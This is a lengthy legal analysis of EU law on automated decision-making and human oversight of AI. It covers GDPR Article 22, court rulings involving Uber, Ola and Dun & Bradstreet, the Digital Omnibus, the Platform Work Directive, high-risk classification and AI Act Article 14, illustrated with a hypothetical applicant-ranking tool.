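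The other two judgments were about access to data. One concerned Uber's systems for matching drivers with passengers, setting prices and averaging ratings. In the other, Ola's drivers wanted to see their "fraud probability score" and "earnings profile", as well as how Ola allocated rides. The companies argued that disclosure would expose trade secrets and weaken their security. Privacy International's *Dutch court rules Uber and Ola Cabs drivers are employees* reports that the judges rejected this and ordered disclosure. (Its title is wrong about the case, which did not concern employment status.)

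In October 2023 an Amsterdam court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties for being slow to comply, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Uber fined €584,000 for lack of transparency in automated firing* (2023). The penalties were owed to the drivers, not to a regulator.

### The right to an explanation

Someone who asks for human review will struggle to challenge an automated decision without knowing the reasons for it. Article 15 of the GDPR therefore entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions under Article 22. The CJEU interpreted this phrase in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), usually known as *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

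A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit information company, had found her credit standing insufficient. An Austrian court held by final decision that Dun & Bradstreet had not told the customer enough about the logic behind the assessment. At the enforcement stage, the Vienna city authorities concluded that the company had already done enough to comply, and the dispute went back to court.

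The CJEU ruled that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her personal data it used and how. Giving her a complex formula would not be enough. The judges suggested it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If a company claims an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the disputed information to the authority or court, which weighs both sides' interests. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* describes this as an in camera procedure, meaning the judge can examine the material without the customer seeing it.

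The ruling also affects human review. If a company cannot tell an applicant which data lowered her score, its reviewer probably doesn't know either and would struggle to judge whether the score was wrong.

### The ranking tool today

The recruiter read the top 20 of 400 applications, and everyone else, including the applicant whom the tool ranked 250th, received an automatic rejection. After the SCHUFA ruling, it would be difficult for the chain to argue that the tool merely sorts applications and the recruiter decides whom to invite, because a rank below 20th always leads to rejection. The chain is in some ways worse placed than the banks. SCHUFA was a separate company that scored people on its own account, whereas a software company that runs a ranking tool on an employer's instructions normally counts as the employer's "processor", which leaves the employer responsible for both the score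 and the rejection.

None of the exceptions fits well. Full automation is hardly necessary, because the recruiter could look through all 400 applications in a little over 13 hours at two minutes each. With 40,000 applications, this would take more than 1,300 hours, and automation might then be necessary. No law authorises the chain to automate the sift, and consent from job applicants is unreliable. The chain is therefore likely to be breaching Article 22 for the 380 people whose applications nobody opened.

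For the 20 applications she did open, whether she made the decisions herself depends on how she worked. If she read each CV, could invite someone the tool had marked down and sometimes did, she made the decisions. If she confirmed the tool's top five within four seconds each, the Amsterdam judges would probably have called her review symbolic.

The cheapest remedy is to use the tool only to sort the applications and have the recruiter look at every one before the chain rejects anyone. Many of these checks can be brief, since it doesn't take long to judge an application for a driving job from someone without a driving licence. But the order itself can influence her, and by the 300th CV she may be skimming.

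The applicant in 250th place can also ask why she was rejected. If the decision was solely automated, the chain would have to give her an explanation she can use, for example that the tool counted a two-year career break against her and that she would have ranked about 60th without it. The chain can only do this if the software company supplies the information, so the contract should require the company to do so. The AI Act's exemption for older systems doesn't affect this duty, because Article 22 of the GDPR applies from a tool's first day of use.

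### The proposal to change Article 22

In November 2025, the Commission proposed the AI Omnibus and a separate law, the Digital Omnibus. The Digital Omnibus would amend the GDPR and other laws, but it has not yet passed.

The Commission's version would replace the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with a statement of when companies may take them. It would also widen the contract exception to apply even if a person could have taken the decision. The Commission's stated reason is legal certainty. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, fears that automated decisions would become the default in areas such as employment and credit, with human intervention "reduced to a formal rather than meaningful safeguard".

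Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec applied the proposal to four past workplace cases for the European Trade Union Institute. According to Turki, they concluded that Uber would have been in a stronger position because it could have argued that automated fraud detection was necessary for its contracts with drivers, even though its staff could have made the decisions. The institute is a trade union body with a side in this debate, but the conclusion follows directly from the proposal's wording. For the ranking tool, the 13 hours of reading would no longer be enough to decide the case against the chain. The chain would still have to show that the automated sift was necessary in some sense and offer human intervention on request. Applicants would then get a review only after being rejected, and only if they knew to ask.

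The proposal would also let companies refuse some requests for access to personal data, such as those from workers seeking evidence for an employment dispute. The Uber and Ola drivers relied on such requests in their cases, so this could matter as much as the change to Article 22.

The member states have softened both changes. A Council draft had dropped the restructuring of Article 22 by March 2026, a change that EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a later draft dated 21 May, again frames the article as a right and keeps the right to human intervention. But its recital 38 retains the Commission's point that a company may automate a decision that a person could also have taken. The draft would let a company refuse a data access request as abusive only if the company can demonstrate an abusive intention.

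The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October (Council, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Talks between the institutions can begin once the Parliament has a position too (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). In June, a joint draft from two parliamentary committees largely kept the safeguards on automated decisions that an earlier civil liberties text had proposed (MLex, *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report*, 2026). The Parliament was still discussing the file in mid-November. Until a final text enters into force, companies have to follow Article 22 as it stands.

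### Platform workers

Drivers and couriers who work through apps should by now have stronger rights than the GDPR gives them. The Platform Work Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2831, required member states to put its rules into national law by 2 December 2026. It applies to "digital labour platforms", companies that use automated systems to organise work that customers order through an app or website. It improves on Article 22 of the GDPR mainly because most of its safeguards cover decisions that an automated system takes *or supports*, so a platform can't avoid those safeguards by adding a person to the process.

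Under the human oversight rules in Article 10 of the directive, a platform must evaluate how its automated systems' individual decisions affect workers at least every two years, with workers' representatives taking part. It must have enough staff for this, with the competence, training and authority to override the system. The AI Act requires similar qualities in overseers, but the directive also protects these staff from dismissal or discipline for doing the job. If they find that decisions have infringed workers' rights, the platform must act to prevent further such decisions, if necessary by changing the system or switching it off. Only a human may decide to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account.

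Article 11 gives individual workers a right to human review. A driver can ask the platform to explain a decision and give her access to a contact person who can discuss it. If the platform suspends her account or refuses to pay her, it must give written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect. She can then request a review, and the platform has two weeks to send a reasoned written reply. If the decision infringed her rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is impossible, compensate her.

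Under these rules, a person would have had to decide whether to deactivate the four drivers, and Uber could not have relied on a contract or consent to let software do it. The directive does not specify how long that person must spend or what they must read, so the Amsterdam court's questions about information and authority are likely to come up again.

A directive binds governments, so workers normally depend on the national law that implements it. Where a government has missed the deadline, a driver generally cannot enforce the directive in court against a private company such as Uber, though judges must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as possible. The driver can still rely on Article 22 of the GDPR. The directive does not help the retail chain's warehouse applicants, because the chain is not a digital labour platform, but it may considerably help a courier who delivers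 the chain's groceries through an app.

### Liability for defective AI

The new Product Liability Directive (EU) 2024/2853 makes it riskier for a manufacturer to sell AI that breaks safety rules, including any rules on human control, though it does not itself require human review. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. National laws implementing it are to cover products placed on the market from 9 December 2026.

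Liability under the directive does not depend on negligence. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. A defect in an AI system may be nearly impossible to prove from outside, but a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. The court must also presume a defect if she shows that the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to protect against the kind of damage she suffered. The manufacturer can try to rebut that presumption.

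Suppose a surgical robot injures a patient because the surgeon had no working way to stop it. If medical device law required a stop control to prevent such injuries, the patient can use the breach to establish that the robot was defective. She cannot yet rely on a breach of Article 14 of the AI Act, because that article does not apply yet. From August 2028 she probably could, at least if the robot falls under Article 14. Until then, a court may still find the robot defective under the ordinary test of whether it is as safe as people are entitled to expect.

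The manufacturer also cannot reduce what it owes the patient by arguing that an alert surgeon would have caught the error. When a defect and another person's mistake together cause an injury, the directive makes the manufacturer fully liable to the victim, though it may be able to recover part of the money from the hospital afterwards. A manufacturer that relies on human oversight to catch its system's faults therefore bears the risk that the oversight fails.

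The directive is of little use to the rejected warehouse applicant. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of private data. It does not cover purely economic loss, such as the wages from a job she didn't get, and discrimination alone does not trigger liability. She has a better claim under Article 82 of the GDPR, which entitles people to compensation for financial and other harm caused by a breach of the regulation, including a breach of Article 22. She would have to prove that the breach caused her loss, which would be hard if 249 people ranked above her.

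## Deciding whether a system is high-risk, and whether a human reviewer changes the answer

Article 22 of the GDPR does not cover the retail chain's rejections if the recruiter really reviews every application. Under the AI Act, however, a tool can be high-risk even if a person takes the final decision, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026).

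The Commission published the draft guidelines on 19 May 2026, more than three months after the Act's deadline. It evidently extended the consultation, because William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) gives a closing date of 23 June, while the European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* page gives 23 July, the date law firms were already using by mid-June. No final version seems to have followed yet, and according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, there is no formal timetable for one. The final guidelines will not be binding, because only the CJEU can interpret the Act authoritatively, but national authorities will probably start from them.

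### Is it an AI system, and what is it for?

Article 3 defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. A filter that rejects every applicant without a forklift licence only applies a rule that a person wrote, so it is probably outside the AI Act. The ranking tool learned from past hiring which applicants to prefer, so it is an AI system.

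The next step is to establish the system's intended purpose, meaning the use the provider intends, including its context and conditions. The evidence is what the provider writes in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. The provider must classify the system before putting it on the market, and the European Commission adds that the classification does not depend on whether anyone has used the system yet.

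### AI in regulated products

The Annex I route covers AI that is a regulated product or a safety component of one, if the product needs a third-party conformity assessment. In the Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council rewrote the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger people or property. New paragraphs in Article 6 exclude systems used solely for purposes such as convenience or performance, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

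In a lift, AI that keeps the doors open when a camera detects a child in the doorway is a safety component. AI that predicts where passengers will call the lift is not one if a wrong prediction only makes them wait, but it would be if a fault in the software could move the lift with its doors open.

Another new paragraph excludes products that need an outside assessment only because of risks unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference. The European Commission drafted its guidance chapter on Annex I before these amendments, so the chapter needs particular care. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) notes that the chapter interprets the conformity assessment condition broadly and may cover more products than businesses had assumed.

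### The eight areas of Annex III

Annex III covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential private and public services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. A system in one of these areas is high-risk under the annex only if it has one of the specific uses listed there. The list is exhaustive, though the Commission can amend it.

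Similar software can be classified differently. A tool that ranks applicants for an employer is on the high-risk list, but a tool that ranks vacancies for a jobseeker is not if only the jobseeker controls it and sees the results. Software that targets adverts for a particular vacancy using users' personal profiles is listed, while software that promotes the company as a pleasant place to work is not. Using AI to assign tasks to whoever holds a forklift permit is not high-risk, but using it to withhold delivery slots from couriers who respond slowly is a listed use because it allocates work according to individual behaviour.

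### The four exceptions

A provider can still take an Annex III system out of the high-risk category if the system meets one of four conditions in Article 6(3). The examples below follow the European Commission's draft.

| Exception | Qualifies | Does not qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Checking a lawyer's bar membership against the official register | Labelling documents in a visa file "useful" or "less useful" |
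| Improving the result of a completed human activity | Flagging contradictions in an official's finished work | Checking the official's decision and proposing a substantially different one |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them | Comparing completed benefits decisions with earlier ones for quality control | Inferring criteria from earlier decisions and proposing a new assessment |
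| Preparatory task | Finding the legal provisions relevant to a benefits claim | Recommending whether to grant the claim |

In most of these pairs, one system falls outside the exception because it evaluates the individual case. The Commission applies the same test to software that writes job descriptions. If a recruiter decides which skills the job needs and the software only writes them up, the software performs a narrow procedural task. If the software chooses the skills, it can influence who gets the job, so the exception doesn't apply.

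The boundary between procedural and preparatory tasks matters less. A preparatory task comes before the assessment, whereas a narrow procedural task can take place during it, and some tasks are both. In one example, the Commission calls a searchable CV database a narrow procedural task but cites the provision on preparatory tasks.

The exception for decision patterns allows the AI a larger role. A benefits agency's system may flag that an official refused a kind of claim that colleagues usually grant, and someone may change the decision as a result. But the official must have finished the assessment first, and a person must then review the discrepancy properly, looking at the original evidence as well as the system's output.

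The Commission interprets all four exceptions narrowly because they depart from rules that protect fundamental rights. A provider cannot avoid those rules by splitting a ranking tool into modules that each perform a harmless task, since the Commission assesses connected systems as a whole.

### Profiling

An Annex III system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it would otherwise fit an exception. The Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, which is automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their work performance, reliability or economic situation. Using people's age or height to predict how they will behave is profiling, though simply sorting them by those facts is not necessarily.

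Customs software that scores shipments by their route and container number does not normally profile anyone. An audit tool that looks for bias in past hiring decisions can qualify for the exception for decision patterns if the data are anonymous. If it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics, it profiles them and loses the exception, even though it doesn't profile any applicants.

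The ranking tool uses personal data to evaluate how well each applicant suits the job. This is profiling, so no exception applies. A provider can save time by checking for profiling before working through the four conditions.

### Does a human reviewer change the answer?

The European Commission treats human involvement as irrelevant to whether a system falls under Annex III, because a reviewer doesn't change what the system is for. The reviewer's role may matter when a provider claims an exemption. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) notes that this role can help show that a task is procedural or preparatory, or that the system only improves finished human work. But the Commission says a provider cannot exempt a system "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement".

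Freshfields calls this one of the draft's most significant clarifications. The opposite reading has some basis in the Act. Article 6(3) begins by exempting systems that pose no significant risk of harm, including by "not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". A provider could argue that its ranking tool has no material influence if a recruiter reads every application and is free to ignore the scores. It could also make full human review a condition of use and point out that conditions of use are part of the intended purpose. Providers have a considerable incentive to argue this, because Articles 9 to 15 would not apply to an exempt system and Article 26 would not apply to its users.

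The rest of the text goes against this argument. Article 6(3) applies the exemption where a system meets one of four conditions, and having a person take the decision is not by itself one of them. The Act also empowers the Commission to add conditions, which would have little point if a provider could already rely on a general claim that its system had no material influence. Recital 53 refers to influence on decision-making "whether human or automated", so a system can materially influence a decision even when a person takes it. The exception for decision patterns expressly mentions human review, which suggests that the legislators included it where they wanted it to count.

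The most persuasive argument that human oversight does not take a system out of the high-risk category seems to be that Article 14 requires such oversight for high-risk systems. If oversight removed a system from the category, a provider that complied with Article 14 would no longer be subject to it.

The Commission's position is weaker for some tools used to manage existing staff. Annex III includes systems intended "to make decisions affecting terms of work-related relationships", such as pay or working hours. In ordinary language, a tool that advises a manager doesn't make decisions, but the Commission extends the phrase to cases where the manager formally decides but relies significantly on the output. This closes a loophole, but it also means that the manager's behaviour can affect the classification, which is hard to reconcile with the Commission's claim that human involvement has no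 effect. The Commission also doesn't explain how much reliance is significant. The CJEU left a similar question open in the SCHUFA case, but under the AI Act the provider has to predict the answer before any manager has used the tool.

None of this helps the maker of the ranking tool. Filtering applications and evaluating candidates are listed high-risk uses regardless of who takes the decision, and the profiling rule would exclude the tool from the exceptions even if the Commission were wrong about human review. A compliance questionnaire that ends once a firm answers that a human takes the final decision will therefore misclassify the tool.

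### What an exempt provider must document and register

From December 2027, a provider that relies on an exception must document its assessment before it markets the system, and register the system in an EU database. According to the draft guidelines, the assessment should describe the system's intended purpose, name the exception, and explain why the system falls under Annex III, why the exception applies, and why the system does not profile people. National authorities can ask to see the assessment.

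The Omnibus kept both duties but shortened the database entry. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that it removed the short summary of the grounds for the exemption and the list of member states where the system is available. The entry still identifies the exception. A retail chain can therefore look up a tool and find that its provider claims a narrow procedural task, but it will not find the reasons. The European Commission encourages deployers to check the database. A careful buyer should also ask for the full assessment, though Article 6 obliges the provider to give it only to authorities.

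An authority that doubts the classification can evaluate the system, order the provider to comply with the high-risk rules, and fine the provider if it misclassified the system to avoid them. A high-risk system is still high-risk if the provider mislabels it, so a buyer that trusted the label could find that it should have appointed an overseer from the start.

### How a deployer becomes a provider

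Under Article 25, a deployer takes on the provider's duties if it does any of the following:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market. A contract may allocate the duties differently.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk afterwards. The retail chain might do this by retraining the ranking tool on its own hiring records, if the original provider had not planned for that and the change affected compliance.
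- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk.

The original provider is then no longer the provider of that particular system, but it must help the new provider. In the Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council specified that this help includes sufficient technical documentation, information on known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. They also made refusal punishable by the same maximum fines as a breach of Article 26. This help matters for human oversight because a new provider can hardly tell overseers what to look for if it doesn't know where the system tends to fail.

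The duty to help has a large exception, which applies if the original provider clearly specified that customers were not to turn its system into a high-risk one.

### A chatbot that screens applicants

Suppose the retail chain subscribes to a general-purpose chatbot, first released in 2028, to write emails and summarise reports. In 2029 the chain's human resources department starts giving it applications for warehouse jobs and asking it to pick the best 20. A recruiter reads those 20 and decides whom to interview.

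The chatbot is an AI system. It isn't part of a regulated product, but filtering job applications is a use listed in Annex III. It evaluates individual applicants, so it profiles them and cannot qualify for an exception. It is therefore high-risk, even though a recruiter makes the final decision. The remaining difficulty is identifying the provider, which depends largely on how the chatbot company describes its product.

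The company might advertise its assistant for every kind of work and publish a customer story about a team that uses it to shortlist candidates, while its terms of service prohibit use in recruitment. The European Commission would disregard the prohibition because the company's other materials promote that use. DLA Piper (2026) says the draft in effect creates a presumption that broadly marketed multi-purpose systems have high-risk purposes unless the provider has clearly excluded those purposes in all its documentation. On this reading, the chatbot company is the provider and must meet Article 14, and the chain is an ordinary deployer with duties under Article 26.

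If the company has excluded recruitment clearly and consistently in its materials, the chatbot is not high-risk as sold. The chain becomes the provider because it has given the chatbot a new purpose. It must carry out risk management, write the technical documentation, complete the conformity assessment and build oversight measures for a model whose inner workings it probably cannot examine. The company may not help, because excluding recruitment likely releases it from the duty to cooperate. In practice, the chain would have to stop screening applicants this way or buy a tool made for recruitment.

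The chain may not have changed the chatbot's intended purpose. The Act defines that purpose as the use the provider intends, and a customer does not obviously change it by typing a prompt. A written instruction from the human resources department to screen every applicant with the chatbot looks like a new purpose, while a recruiter trying it once against company policy looks more like misuse. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25 that may clarify how to distinguish the two.

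The chain could still use the chatbot for some recruitment work without becoming the provider of a high-risk system. Under the draft, converting CVs into a common format can be a preparatory task, and sending acknowledgement emails is a narrow procedural one. But the chain itself would need to keep recruiters to such tasks, because a recruiter who asks the chatbot to reformat CVs can ask it to rank them in the next message.

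## What the provider must build under Article 14

The applicant-ranking tool is high-risk, so the software company that provides it will have to meet Article 14 for any version it first markets on or after 2 December 2027. The article concerns what the tool allows people to do.

### Design, aim and proportion

Paragraph 1 requires the provider to design the system, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools", so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The law therefore covers the interface too. If the ranking tool only added a column of scores to a spreadsheet, the recruiter could read the scores but would have no help judging them. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 73*, the provider should identify the oversight measures before it markets the system, so an override button promised for a later update would come too late.

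Under paragraph 2, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, both in intended use and in "reasonably foreseeable misuse". Such misuse is use outside the intended purpose that results from predictable human behaviour. Instructions may tell recruiters to read every application, but a recruiter with 400 applications and one free afternoon will probably read only the top 20. The provider can foresee this, so it has to design for it, for example by blocking rejections of applications that nobody has opened.

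Article 14(3) requires oversight measures to be commensurate with the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. A tool that sends rejections by itself needs stronger oversight than one that only sorts a list. But Griesel and Matschak (2025), in *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal*, point out that Article 14 applies only to systems the law already treats as high-risk, which leaves little room to argue for light oversight.

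Paragraph 3 lets the provider build oversight measures into the system, where technically feasible, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The software company might build in the block on rejections and specify that a recruiter should handle no more than 30 applications an hour. Selling a bare ranking engine with the instruction "have a human check the results" is unlikely to be enough, although paragraph 3 alone would allow it. Paragraph 1 requires a design that people can oversee, and Article 9 gives design priority over instructions.

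### The five abilities

Article 14(4), in the European Commission's consolidated text, lists five things the overseer must be able to do. The provider has to enable them "as appropriate and proportionate", so it can argue that one of them matters little for its product, though it would be wise to record why.

Point (a) requires that the overseer can understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations and monitor it for anomalies. The ranking tool's designer would need to state plainly what the tool does badly, such as judging foreign qualifications or long career breaks, and repeat this next to the applications concerned, because a recruiter may not remember a manual she read months earlier. For monitoring, she needs figures on the whole batch, including how many CVs the software failed to read and what shares of men and of women reached the top 20. If every scanned CV scores zero,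 she will notice it much sooner from these figures than by opening applications one at a time.

Point (b), on automation bias, requires only that the overseer be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on the output. VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), a summary from the German electrical engineering association, calls this "Prevention of automation bias", which overstates the requirement, because a recruiter can know about the bias and still show it. A banner that reads "scores may be wrong" might satisfy the wording of point (b), though she would probably stop noticing it within a week. To serve paragraph 2's aim, a designer could have the tool prompt her to enter her own rating before it shows the score, or alert her when she has confirmed 30 recommendations in a row within a few seconds each.

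Under point (c), the overseer must be able to interpret the output correctly. A score of 62 could mean a 62% chance that the applicant is suitable, a match with 62% of the listed requirements, or a better result than 62% of the other applicants. The screen has to make clear which meaning applies. It should also show which parts of the application raised or lowered the score, and when two scores are too close for the difference to matter.

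Many explanation tools use a second, simpler model to approximate the one being explained. Griesel and Matschak warn that this can produce "ersatz understanding", a sense of insight that doesn't match how the system works. If the tool attributes a low score to a missing certificate when the cause was a career break, the recruiter will check the wrong thing. The designer therefore has to test the explanations against the model itself. Point (c) refers only to the interpretation tools "available", and Griesel and Matschak find it unclear whether the provider must use state-of-the-art ones.

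Point (d) requires controls that let the overseer decide "in any particular situation" not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. The recruiter needs to be able to hide the scores and read applications in order of arrival, invite the applicant ranked 250th, and withdraw a rejection, which would be much easier if rejections went out after a two-day delay. The effort involved also matters, because if she can accept the ranking with one click but must justify any change in writing, she has a reason to accept it.

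Point (e) covers intervening in the system's operation or bringing it to a halt in a safe state with a "stop" button or similar procedure. A halt would not be safe for applicants if queued rejections still went out, or if unprocessed applications expired when the vacancy closed. The stop button should freeze all outgoing messages and give the recruiter the full, unranked list of applicants.

### Two people for a biometric match

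Paragraph 5 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as comparing faces from a stadium's cameras with a list of banned fans. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority separately confirm it. The oversight measures must ensure this, so the software might keep a match locked until two stewards have compared the images under their own accounts, neither seeing the other's answer. The rule doesn't cover verification, such as a gate that checks whether a traveller matches her passport photo.

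The requirement that two people confirm a biometric match does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A member state could therefore let a single police officer act on a match, although a false match in these areas can lead to an arrest or a deportation. The rest of Article 14 would still apply to the system.

### What changed between 2021 and the final text

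The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the Parliament adopted its amendments in June 2023. The two institutions and the Council then negotiated the final wording. Griesel and Matschak compare the versions, which differ mainly on four points.

| Subject | Commission proposal | Final text | Effect of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Overseers can "fully understand" the system's capacities and limitations | They can "properly understand" the relevant ones | Overseers need not grasp everything about a complex model |
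| Proportion | Article 14 does not expressly tie the measures to the level of risk | Measures must be commensurate with risk, autonomy and context | Providers can justify different levels of oversight |
| Stopping | A stop button or similar procedure | The procedure must bring the system to a halt in a safe state | An abrupt shutdown may not comply |
| Biometric matches | Two people confirm each match | Two people confirm it separately, but the law can exempt police, migration, border and asylum uses | Stricter for most users, potentially weaker for these authorities |

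Lawmakers changed "fully" to "properly", conceding that full understanding was hardly possible. The Parliament had suggested "sufficient" understanding for the same reason. The recruiter's task is still demanding under the final wording, because the limitations relevant to her work include any that could keep a suitable applicant from getting the job.

The Parliament also wanted paragraph 1 to require effective oversight "as proportionate to the risks". The negotiators put proportionality in paragraphs 3 and 4 instead. A provider can therefore argue about which measures its system needs, but has less basis for arguing that low risk excuses ineffective oversight.

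The Parliament proposed an exception to the stop requirement for cases where human interference would increase the risks or harm the system's performance. The final text omits it, which Griesel and Matschak find hard to understand. Their example is AI that monitors a patient's vital signs during an operation, where switching it off could be fatal. The requirement of a "safe state" partly solves this, because a designer can have the stop procedure hand over to a conventional monitor, but it does not help where a doctor's intervention is itself the danger.

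Another proposal would have required providers to make overseers specifically aware of automation bias. The negotiators replaced it with a general duty on AI literacy. For providers, that duty covers their own staff and others who operate AI systems on their behalf. The ranking tool's provider therefore has no separate duty to train the retail chain's recruiter about the bias, although Article 9 may require it to offer training where appropriate.

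### From the risk analysis to the instructions

The provider must use its risk management system under Article 9 to identify the errors an overseer should look for, because Article 14 does not list them. It must also adopt measures until it can judge the remaining risk acceptable. Article 9 requires the provider first to eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, then to control those it cannot eliminate, and also to give deployers information and, where appropriate, training.

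A provider therefore cannot leave recruiters to catch a fault that it could reasonably have fixed. Suppose tests show that the ranking tool places applicants with career breaks about 40 places too low on average, and retraining reduces this to 10. The remaining gap is then left to human oversight. The tool could mark these applications for a closer look, and the provider could explain why in the instructions. If the provider skipped the retraining and only added the mark, it would probably breach Article 9, even if recruiters checked the marked applications carefully.

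The Commission's expert group suggested in 2019 that extensive testing could make up for limited supervision. Griesel and Matschak note that the Act's requirements are cumulative, and consider it unclear whether a provider that exceeds one can do less under Article 14. They expect any such allowance to be small.

*From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026), by Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues at Siemens and the Technical University of Munich, concludes that the Act leaves providers to identify most specific risks themselves. The researchers split Articles 9 to 15 into 87 requirements, of which 27 directly address risks specific to AI. Eight of the 12 requirements in Article 14 address such risks, including automation bias and the lack of a way to intervene. All 18 requirements in Article 9 concern process. The researchers warn against using their list as a compliance checklist. The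 exact counts are uncertain, because the four people who classified the requirements had similar engineering backgrounds and agreed least about which ones address AI-specific risks. But the conclusion about Article 9 is sound, since the article names no particular technical fault.

The provider must then use the instructions for use to tell deployers what it has learned. Under Article 13, the instructions must describe the oversight measures, including the technical means of interpreting the output. They must also cover foreseeable circumstances that may create the risks identified under Article 9, and the information deployers need to interpret the output. For the ranking tool, "recruiters should exercise appropriate judgement" would describe almost nothing. A more useful instruction would be "Read every application marked 'career break' before rejecting it, because the tool ranks these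 about 10 places too low", which tells the recruiter what to do and lets her employer estimate how long it will take.

The instructions and controls also have to suit the people who will use them. Article 9 only requires the provider to give "due consideration" to the knowledge and training it can expect of a deployer, which Griesel and Matschak consider an easy standard to meet. Yet the deployer's ability to oversee the system depends on how well the provider fits the instructions and controls to those people.

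### Must a person approve each decision?

The ranking tool could hold every rejection until the recruiter approves it, or send rejections automatically while she watches and can step in. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) compares the first arrangement, a human in the loop, to a gate and the second, a human on the loop, to a switch. Lawyers and providers need to know whether Article 14 requires a human in the loop.

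Several parts of the text favour approval. Point (b) refers to systems that provide recommendations "for decisions to be taken by natural persons". Point (d) requires that the overseer be able to disregard the output in any particular situation, which is of little use for an application she never sees. Paragraph 2's aim of preventing risks also favours it, because a rejected applicant seldom learns that the tool made a mistake and so is unlikely to prompt a correction. In a 2021 policy document on law enforcement, migration and asylum, the Commission likewise took the view that AI should assist and a person should always take the final decision.

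The stronger reading is that Article 14 requires only the ability to intervene. Paragraph 4 lists abilities and includes no duty to approve. An overseer can "reverse" an output only after the system has produced it, and "interrupt" a system only while it is running. Paragraph 3 expressly allows for different levels of autonomy. Most importantly, paragraph 5 forbids action on a biometric match without human confirmation and presents this as an additional requirement. If Article 14 already required approval of every decision, paragraph 5 would only need to raise the number of people from one to two.

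The drafting history also supports this reading. The Commission's 2020 white paper on AI listed prior human approval as one of several possible forms of oversight. Griesel and Matschak observe that none of the main drafts of Article 14 made such approval a general requirement. They also consider it an open question whether oversight must take place in real time.

Even so, approval may be the only adequate measure for a particular system, because measures must match the risks and the context. This is probably true of the ranking tool, at least for rejections. A recruiter watching a dashboard can see that the tool has rejected 380 people, but not that one of them was the best candidate. By contrast, a warehouse operator watching robots on camera can see a robot heading for a shelf and stop it.

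Baum and Laux go further and argue that overseeing a decision is never a necessary step in making it. On their account, a recruiter who must approve each rejection is part of the decision process, and its overseer needs some distance from it. They accept that one person can do both jobs but warn that this creates conflicts of interest and a risk of automation bias. Possible remedies include a second overseer who reviews overall patterns, and software that flags where the recruiter's judgement departs from an independent benchmark. Baum and Laux are proposing general terms and do not claim to interpret the Act's. Article 14 does not prevent the recruiter from both deciding and overseeing, and point (b) seems to expect it.

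Unlike Article 14, Article 22 of the GDPR applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Baum and Laux argue that a well-prepared overseer who can stop the system may protect people better than someone who approves everything without thinking. This is plausible, but the two articles differ less in practice than in wording, because courts and data protection authorities already look for meaningful human involvement under Article 22. Article 22 also has exceptions for contracts and consent, whereas an applicant's consent does not release a provider from Article 14.

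The AI Act leaves the GDPR's rules on automated decisions unchanged. A provider could therefore comply with Article 14 by building a good switch and still sell a tool whose automatic mode most employers cannot lawfully use to reject applicants. An approval step would let its customers comply with both laws, provided their recruiters actually read the applications.

### What "effective" can mean

The Act does not define effective oversight. Baum and Laux propose that an overseer must be systematically prepared, and in a position to monitor consciously and intervene, to reduce the risks from AI "substantially". They concede that a threshold is hard to set when nobody has an objective measure of "safe enough". Teichmann (2026), in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, finds the same gap in Article 9, which requires the remaining risk to be acceptable but gives no figure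 for how much bias or intrusion into privacy is acceptable. He expects standards bodies and regulators to develop such measures over time.

On the least demanding reading, oversight is effective if users have the five abilities. For example, the recruiter can find the override button, knows what the scores mean and has seen the warning about automation bias. Paragraph 1 partly supports this reading because it requires only that people "can" oversee the system. But an inspector could confirm that users have all five abilities even if they miss nearly every error, and such oversight would do little to achieve the aim in paragraph 2.

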